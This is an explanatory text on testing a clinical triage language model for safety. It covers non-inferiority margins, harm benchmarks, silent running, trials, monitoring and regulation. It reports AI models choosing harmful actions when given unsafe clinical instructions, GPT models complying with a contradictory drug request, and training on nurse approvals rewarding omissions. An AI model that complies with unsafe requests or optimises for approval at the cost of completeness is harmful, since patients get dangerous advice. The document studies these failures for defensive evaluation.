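The developers run the SFT model and the tuned model on the same red-flag cases. For the safety case, they must show that the tuned model isn't meaningfully more dangerous than the SFT model. Finding no significant difference isn't enough, because almost any two models will show no significant difference if the test is small enough.

In *ResidencyRL*, Liévin, Schmidgall and colleagues at Google (2026) trained Gemini 3.5 Flash in simulated consultations of up to 60 turns. One language model played the patient, and another scored each consultation for diagnosis, management and communication and subtracted points for safety violations. The training used no physician rankings. Board-certified clinicians then compared 97 pairs of consultations, with one from the original model and one from the trained model in each pair, without knowing which was which.

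The clinicians preferred the trained model overall in 87.6 percent of cases and the original in 10.3 percent. On accuracy, defined here as the absence of invented facts, they saw no difference in 77.3 percent of cases. The average accuracy rating was +0.07 (95 percent confidence interval −0.06 to +0.21) on a scale from −2 (original much better) to +2 (trained model much better). The difference was not significant (p = 0.229), and Liévin and colleagues take this to confirm that training "does not introduce factual degradation".

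That conclusion needs a non-inferiority test. Before the study, the researchers choose a margin δ, the largest loss they would accept. The new model is non-inferior if

lower limit of the confidence interval for (new − old) > −δ

The trained model passes with a margin of 0.10 points, since the interval's lower bound of −0.06 is above −0.10, but it fails with a margin of 0.05. The margin has to be chosen before anyone sees the interval, because nobody can choose it fairly afterwards.

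For a safety claim, the developers should also set the margin on the rate of severe failures, which means more for patients than an average rating. If the trained model had been "much worse" in three of the 97 consultations and equal in all the others, its average would have been −0.06, which looks negligible even if the model invented dangerous information in all three.

*ResidencyRL* reports how often the model rated a case as less urgent than it was. On 200 simulated consultations with difficult patients, who might play down their symptoms or resist advice to go to hospital, the rate was 4.0 percent for the original model and 4.5 percent for the trained model. Liévin and colleagues call this essentially unchanged. If the two sets of results are treated as independent, the 95 percent confidence interval for the change is −3.5 to +4.5 percentage points. The upper end would have to be below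 +1 to show non-inferiority with a margin of one percentage point, but it is far above that, and the true rate could have doubled.

A test that runs both models on the same cases needs roughly

n = 7.84 × (share of cases on which exactly one model fails) / δ²

The 7.84 is (1.96 + 0.84)², where 1.96 corresponds to a 95 percent confidence interval and 0.84 to an 80 percent chance of passing if the models are equally safe. If each model fails on 4 percent of cases, and half of each model's failures are on cases the other also fails, then exactly one of the two fails on 4 percent of cases. With a margin of 0.01, the developers need about 3,100 cases.

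A non-inferiority margin of one percentage point may be reasonable for deliberately difficult cases. For the red-flag messages in the triage model's safety claim, it would be ten times the limit of 1 in 1,000. Non-inferiority to the SFT model also isn't enough by itself, because that model may already be too dangerous to use.

The trained model did improve on other safety measures. It missed a red flag in 31.5 percent of the difficult consultations, down from 45.5 percent. That is a large improvement, but the rate is still nearly one in three, and the grading used the same rubric as the training.

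### Benchmarks that count harm

Most medical benchmarks count correct diagnoses. In KlinikeBench, which Fang and colleagues used to test 31 models, Claude Opus 5 diagnosed 90.7 percent of simulated patients correctly but passed only 29.4 percent of cases in full. To pass, a model also had to ask about every essential topic, order every required test and stay within limits on what it could do. A model could therefore fail a case by forgetting one question, so the failed cases weren't necessarily dangerous. But the diagnosis score alone clearly doesn't reflect many of the omissions.

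*First, do NOHARM* (Wu, Nateghi Haredasht and colleagues, 2025) measures potential harm directly. Its benchmark, NOHARM, which appeared in a fully revised version in July 2026, uses electronic consultations at Stanford, in which a primary care physician writes to a specialist for advice. The team disguised the patients' details and kept 100 cases, ten from each of ten specialties. Specialists also chose ten changes to each case that shouldn't affect the advice, such as adding an unrelated past illness, creating another 1,000 versions.

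Eight language models suggested good and bad actions a physician might take in each case, and physicians condensed the suggestions to 4,249 actions. Three physicians, including at least two specialists, independently rated each action from 1 to 9. A 1 means that taking the action could cause severe harm, and a 9 means that omitting it could. An error counts as severe only if all three agreed. Another language model matches each answer to the list of actions. Its matches agreed with physicians' about as well as physicians' agreed with each other (kappa of 0.80 and 0.78).

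Among the models in the main analysis, the share of cases with potential for severe harm ranged from 2.9 to 24.6 percent. More than 80 percent of the severe errors were omissions. This is a problem for anyone relying on preference rankings, because omissions are the errors that rankers find hardest to see.

The team also scored an imaginary adviser who recommends nothing, and found potential for severe harm in 37 percent of cases. Every model did better, but the result also means that only 37 of the 100 cases contain an action whose omission could cause severe harm. If omissions account for four-fifths of the worst model's 24.6 percent severe-harm rate, that model left out something essential in roughly half of those 37 cases.

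The share of omissions is probably somewhat inflated. The grading model was strict and often counted an action as missing when the answer only implied it, and many of the omissions concerned counseling and follow-up. Wu and colleagues also point out that the figures describe what could happen if a clinician treated the answer as complete advice, not how often patients were injured.

With 11 versions of each case and a correlation of 0.5 between their results, the benchmark's 1,100 items also provide only as much information as about 183 independent cases. By the rule of three, even a perfect score would leave a 95 percent upper confidence bound of about 1.6 percent on the error rate. NOHARM can expose a model that is far too dangerous for triage, but it can't show that a model's error rate is below 1 in 1,000.

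Vendors have claimed more than the NOHARM results support. *Doximity Outranks OpenEvidence, Frontier Models in Independent Stanford-Harvard Study* (Mullie, 2026) says that Doximity's assistant outperformed OpenEvidence and leading general models, and Fortune (2026) reported that it came first. AMBOSS's *Independent benchmark* (2026) claims first place for a different product. NOHARM has several measures and prompts, which may explain how both products could come first. On severe errors, the four specialized clinical tools did better than the general models, but Wu and colleagues found no significant differences among the four.

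Any triage benchmark has to count needless escalations as well as missed urgent cases, because a model that sent everyone to hospital would never miss an urgent case. Cortico (2026), a company that sells software to clinics, tested 11 models on 250 simulated patients. According to its press release, the safest, GPT-5.2, missed 5 of 156 urgent cases but escalated 71 percent of the routine ones.

A model that raises too many alarms can still miss emergencies. Tangermann's *ChatGPT Health Is Staggeringly Bad at Recognizing Life-Threatening Medical Emergencies* describes an independent test of OpenAI's consumer health assistant, published in *Nature Medicine* after the product's launch. The test used 60 clinician-written cases in nearly 1,000 variations. ChatGPT Health told patients to stay at home or book an appointment in more than half of the emergencies, and sent 64 percent of those who needed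 no immediate care to an emergency department. OpenAI replied that the study misinterpreted how people use the product. A single average of the urgency ratings could have hidden both failures, because ratings that were too low would offset ratings that were too high.

Jia, Omar and colleagues (2026) report in *OpenEvidence errs on the safe side in a structured test* that another medical chatbot missed 51.6 percent of emergencies in an earlier test. They then tested OpenEvidence, a tool for physicians, and its errors leaned towards caution, as the title indicates. A developer therefore can't assume that one medical chatbot's triage failures will reappear in another.

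### Adversarial testing and repeated runs

In the ChatGPT Health test, the assistant was almost 12 times more likely to play down symptoms after a friend or the patient had said they weren't serious. People can say this without malice, so adversarial testing for a clinical model should include ordinary pressure as well as deliberate attacks.

In *Obedience to Unsafe Clinical Instructions*, Omar, Agbareia and colleagues (2026), a team led from Mount Sinai in New York, tested how 20 models responded to unsafe requests. Each prompt described a clinical situation, made an unsafe request and listed four possible actions, two of them harmful. In one, the previous day's notes called for repeat blood tests within a week, but someone asked the model not to arrange them, to reduce the workload. Some prompts presented the request as a superior's order, as urgent, or as somebody else's responsibility.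 Some also included a safety reminder telling the model to verify or escalate if a choice conflicted with patient safety.

| | Harmful choices without a reminder | With a reminder |
|---|---|---|
| All cases | 16.6% | 10.1% |
| Written scenarios | 10.6% | 7.2% |
| Cases based on real discharge records | 46.6% | 24.5% |

The journal version appeared in *Communications Medicine* in September 2026. Market Business News reports that the reminder helped 19 of the 20 models. One in ten choices was still harmful, as were almost one in four in the cases based on real records. A developer who tested only on written scenarios would have badly underestimated the problem, though the two sets of cases also involve different tasks.

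Pressure from a superior added little to the rate of harmful choices, although Omar and colleagues interpret the results as obedience to authority. Without a reminder, models made harmful choices 14.3 percent of the time under no pressure and 16.0 percent of the time when a superior gave the order. Most failures came from the unsafe request alone, so the triage developers should test plain requests first.

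The more than 10 million answers come from 601 cases, of which 501 are variations on 50 templates. Twenty models answered each case ten times under each of 84 combinations of pressure, wording and reminder. The number of answers makes the confidence intervals extremely narrow, but it doesn't make the 601 cases more representative of real hospital patients.

The ten repetitions are the most useful part of the design. According to Market Business News, the model gave the same category of answer every time in 80.4 percent of the ten-run groups, and the category varied in the other 19.6 percent. Some of those varying groups switched between safe and harmful answers, while others may have alternated between two safe ones. Consistent answers can also be unsafe, because a model can make the same harmful choice all ten times.

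A test that runs each case once may happen to produce a better draft than the one a patient receives. The table shows the chance of seeing at least one failure on a case.

| Chance of failure on each run | 1 run | 10 runs | 30 runs |
|---|---|---|---|
| 1% | 1% | 10% | 26% |
| 5% | 5% | 40% | 79% |
| 10% | 10% | 65% | 96% |
| 50% | 50% | over 99% | over 99% |

Suppose the triage model drafts ten replies to each of 300 red-flag messages. Six messages fail every time, and 30 fail once in ten runs, so the average failure rate is 90 out of 3,000, or 3 percent. A single run would give the same rate on average, with about nine failures, but it would reveal only about three of the 30 unstable cases. For the safety claim, the developers should use the average rate and count 300 cases, not 3,000. For the hazard log, they should read every failed reply to these 36 messages.

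Repeating tests also helps developers avoid mistaking a lucky pass for a repair. If the model fails on a message half the time, it will pass a single retest half the time even if the developers have changed nothing. Small differences between models are just as unreliable when each case is run only once. In the KlinikeBench results, which come from one run per case, GPT-6 Astra beats GPT-5.6 Sol by 24.3 to 23.7 percent, a difference of two cases out of 333.

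Another test checks whether the model goes along with requests that make no sense. Researchers at Mass General Brigham, a hospital group in Boston, told models that Tylenol had new side effects and asked for a note advising people to take acetaminophen, the same drug, instead. The GPT models complied every time. When the researchers told the models they could refuse and asked them to recall the medical facts first, the GPT models refused and gave the right reason in 94 percent of cases. A similar test of the triage model could have the man on warfarin write that he knows to avoid ibuprofen and will take Nurofen, a brand of ibuprofen.

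Clinicians can also play the patients. Hippocratic AI, which sells voice agents that telephone patients, says that thousands of licensed clinicians tested its system in simulated calls. But clinicians may be easier for the system to talk to than real patients, because they know what it should ask.

### Silent running on live messages

In silent running, the model drafts a reply to every real message, but the nurses don't see the drafts and work as usual. The model's errors can't reach anyone, and it is tested on messages with the spelling mistakes, missing facts and odd combinations that invented cases lack.

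The practices receive about 330 red-flag messages a month. A month without a dangerous draft would give an upper bound of about 0.9 percent on the rate of dangerous drafts for these messages. Collecting the 3,000 messages needed for the limit of 1 in 1,000 would take nine months. The developers could shorten this by adding practices, or use silent running mainly to check that the failure rate on live messages resembles the rate in earlier tests.

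Testers also have to find out which messages contained a red flag. Nurses miss some, so reviewers should read every message on which the nurse and the model disagree, plus a random sample of those that both considered routine, since both may miss a blow to the head that a patient mentions in passing. Emergency admissions in the following days can reveal others, though a patient can have a serious red flag and come to no harm.

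During a silent trial, the model's output should stay hidden unless the model marks a message as an emergency and the nurse has marked it as routine. That patient may need help now, so a clinician outside the normal workflow should look at the message within a fixed time, perhaps an hour, and phone the patient if the model is right. The developers should record these interventions because they change the outcomes the study measures.

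The developers should run the exact version they intend to release, with the same instructions and the same limit on message length, without showing its drafts to nurses. They still won't learn how nurses behave when they can see a draft.

### A supervised trial with real patients

*Safety of a large language model-based clinical decision support system* describes a decision aid used in African primary care clinics. Evaluators judged that 115 of 1,469 responses (7.8 percent) contained potentially harmful recommendations, and 37 of these responses raised major concerns. Clinicians appeared to have fully adopted the harmful advice in 25 of the 115 cases, partly adopted it in 42, and ignored it in 48.

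The evaluators also judged that 1,455 of the 1,469 responses agreed with local guidelines. Even if the other 14 were all potentially harmful, at least 101 of the 115 potentially harmful responses were judged to agree with the guidelines. A check against guidelines is useful but would have missed most of the potentially harmful responses.

The other study, *Generative AI-enabled clinical decision support system in primary care*, was a cluster-randomized trial, which assigns whole groups of clinicians or patients to use the tool or not. An expert panel reviewed 1,000 pieces of advice attached to the tool's most serious alerts. The panel rated 91.8 percent as mostly or definitely safe and appropriate, and 4.2 percent as unsafe or inappropriate to some degree. Clinicians followed the advice fully in 19.5 percent of these encounters and partly in 57.3 percent. The panel considered the clinicians'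 decisions justified in only 28.4 percent. Unlike in the first study, the larger problem in this trial may have been that clinicians didn't use good advice.

The trial also compared what happened to patients with particular conditions. An odds ratio of 1 means no difference between the groups.

| Outcome | Odds ratio with the tool | 95% confidence interval |
|---|---|---|
| Correct use of antibiotics | 0.86 | 0.48 to 1.55 |
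| Incorrect prescribing of malaria drugs | 0.76 | 0.17 to 3.43 |
| New diagnosis of high blood pressure | 0.85 | 0.67 to 1.08 |
| Start of treatment for high blood pressure | 0.68 | 0.37 to 1.23 |
| Diagnosis of acute malnutrition in children | 0.91 | 0.50 to 1.64 |

None of these differences was significant. But the results are compatible with the tool halving the odds of correct antibiotic use or raising them by half, so the trial shows neither benefit nor non-inferiority on these outcomes. The outcomes also measure what clinicians did, not whether patients recovered.

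A large set of expert ratings can thus look reassuring even when the results for patients are unknown. Physician satisfaction is even weaker evidence. NOHARM included a randomized study in which 101 physicians each wrote plans for six cases, two of them with any resource they liked, which produced 202 responses for that part. OpenEvidence (2026) announced that physicians had used its tool in 22.3 percent of those responses and all other external AI tools combined in 19.8 percent, and called such revealed preference "the most demanding metric of a clinical tool". The percentages correspond to 45 and 40 responses. Even a much larger lead would show only which tools physicians like to use.

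In the same study, physicians with access to AI wrote better plans, by the benchmark's rubric, than those with conventional resources. They still scored below the best models alone, mainly because they left out good recommendations the assistant had given them. Wu and colleagues calculate that if physicians had added all the assistant's recommendations to their own plans, they would have scored higher than they did and higher than the assistant. But the study used written cases, and routinely adopting every recommendation is dangerous when some are wrong.

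For the triage model, the developers should randomize practices, because a nurse who has seen drafts may later answer differently without them. This requires a larger trial. If 20 practices each contribute 150 red-flag patients and results within a practice have a correlation of 0.02, the 3,000 patients provide about as much information as 750 independent patients.

The main outcome could be the share of red-flag patients who reach urgent care within the recommended time, with a non-inferiority margin fixed in advance. Emergency admissions and deaths among patients told to wait are more important but too rare for the trial to compare their rates precisely, so the developers should count and investigate every one. They should also record needless hospital visits, nurses' time and patients' satisfaction.

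During the trial, a second clinician reads each reply before the practice sends it. This protects patients but removes some of the errors the trial is meant to measure, so the analysis must use the nurse's version from before this review. A committee independent of the developers should be able to pause the trial after a single death or serious injury while it investigates.

### Release and monitoring

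A limited release removes the second clinician in a few practices at a time. From then on, the developers depend on monitoring to detect harm. Few harms appear in incident reports, because someone has to notice the harm, connect it to the draft and take the time to report it. A rise in reports may mean that the model has become more dangerous or only that staff have become more willing to report.

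Even with perfect reporting, the practices would be slow to detect a rise in dangerous drafts. At the limit of 1 in 1,000, they would see about four a year. If they raised an alarm at nine in a year, chance alone would trigger it in about 2 percent of years at that rate. If the true rate doubled to eight a year, they would still raise no alarm in about six years out of ten.

The developers therefore need to look for failures. Each month, clinicians who don't know what the nurse decided should review a random sample of replies. Most of the sample should be drafts that the nurse sent unchanged, because nurses have already caught the problems in drafts they corrected. If acceptance had been the measure of success in the African clinics, the 25 harmful responses that clinicians fully adopted would have counted as successes. The developers should also rerun a fixed set of red-flag cases every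 week, which can detect a technical change, such as a supplier's update to the underlying model, within days.

Monitoring by specialty is necessary because a new drug or guideline may affect only one field, but it produces more false alarms. Suppose audits find an average of two severe failures per quarter in each of twelve specialties. An alarm set at six failures would go off by chance in 1.7 percent of quarters for any one specialty, and in 18 percent of quarters for at least one of the twelve. Raising the threshold to seven lowers the 18 percent to about 5 percent. A smaller rise can still prompt someone to read the cases.

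The mix of messages can change while the model stays the same. If the practices add the form to their phone app, they may receive shorter messages from younger patients. The developers should track message length, age, language and the share of each specialty, and repeat silent running if these move outside the tested range.

### When approval becomes training data

Once a model is in use, nurses send, edit or delete thousands of drafts every week. These actions may not reflect their true preferences, but they are an appealing source of new rankings because they cost nothing and come from real work.

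Nurses' decisions to send or edit drafts are much worse training data than the physician rankings used in the original training. A nurse sees one draft, with nothing to compare it to. She may send it because it is good, because she is in a hurry or because she missed the same thing the model missed. Suppose nurses send 90 percent of drafts with a subtle omission unedited, because nothing looks wrong, but only 70 percent of drafts with an unnecessary warning, because they delete the warning. Training on these decisions would favor the omission. The next model would then leave out more warnings, and the acceptance rate would rise.

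Some companies, including Doximity, already use this kind of feedback. Mullie, who heads medical AI there, writes that "every physician edit becomes structured feedback" and that reviews help to find omitted recommendations. According to Fortune, Doximity's reviewers check answers against the cited sources. Their edits should therefore be better evidence than a busy user's click. But checking the cited sources won't show what the model left out, and Mullie gives no figure for how many omissions the reviewers catch.

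The triage developers can use nurses' decisions to choose cases, then have vetted physicians rank several new drafts for each one. The physicians would not know which draft the nurse sent, and some drafts would contain planted errors. The developers should include drafts that nurses accepted as well as those they edited. They should also hide drafts from nurses for a small random share of messages, perhaps 2 percent, so they can still see what nurses do unaided.

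### What to repeat after a change

Good results for the old version don't guarantee good results for the retrained one, because retraining can introduce new failures in cases that the new rankings didn't cover. Changing the instructions can matter as much as changing the model. In the Mount Sinai experiment, a one-sentence reminder changed the rate of harmful choices by 22 percentage points on the cases based on real records. In NOHARM, a prompt asking for complete recommendations improved the general models but made the specialized clinical tools worse. According to UA.News' *Safety reminders reduced harmful AI choices*, the Mount Sinai researchers propose automating such tests and repeating them after every update.

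| Change | What the developers repeat |
|---|---|
| New rankings for the same intended use | Consistency and safety checks on the rankings, reward-model tests, comparison with earlier versions, harm and adversarial tests, a short silent run |
| New instructions to the model | Comparison with earlier versions, harm and adversarial tests; a test with nurses if the drafts look different |
| New underlying model | Everything from the first comparison onwards, including the supervised trial |
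| New patient group or specialty | The safety claim and hazard log, then every test for that group |

Each retrained version needs to be tested on some new red-flag cases and compared with the first approved version as well as the latest one. If each version is allowed to be up to one percentage point worse than the one before, the fifth retrained version could be five points worse than the original without any version failing a test.

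Regulators have begun to let developers plan such changes in advance. In the US, the FDA's final guidance on predetermined change control plans lets a developer submit the plan with the device. The plan describes the intended changes, how the developer will make and test them, and their risks. Changes that follow the authorized plan don't need a new submission. A plan for the triage model could cover retraining on new rankings from physicians who pass the same qualification test, with the same limits on failures. Extending the model to children would change the intended use and fall outside the plan. Replacing vetted physicians' rankings with nurses' clicks would also need explicit authorization, even if the training code stayed the same.

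In 2023 the UK's medicines and devices regulator, the MHRA, published non-binding guiding principles for predetermined change control plans with the FDA and Health Canada. Separately, the NHS standard DCB0129 requires manufacturers to apply their risk management process to modifications, so they must revisit the hazard log and safety case for each new version.

In the EU, a substantial modification of a high-risk AI system requires a new conformity assessment. The AI Act makes an exception for systems that continue to learn after release, if the developer specified the changes in advance and the first assessment covered them. The Medical Device Regulation also applies, and the notified body may have to approve any change that could affect safety. A developer selling in all three markets could use one testing protocol but would have to check separately which changes each regulator allows without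 a new review.
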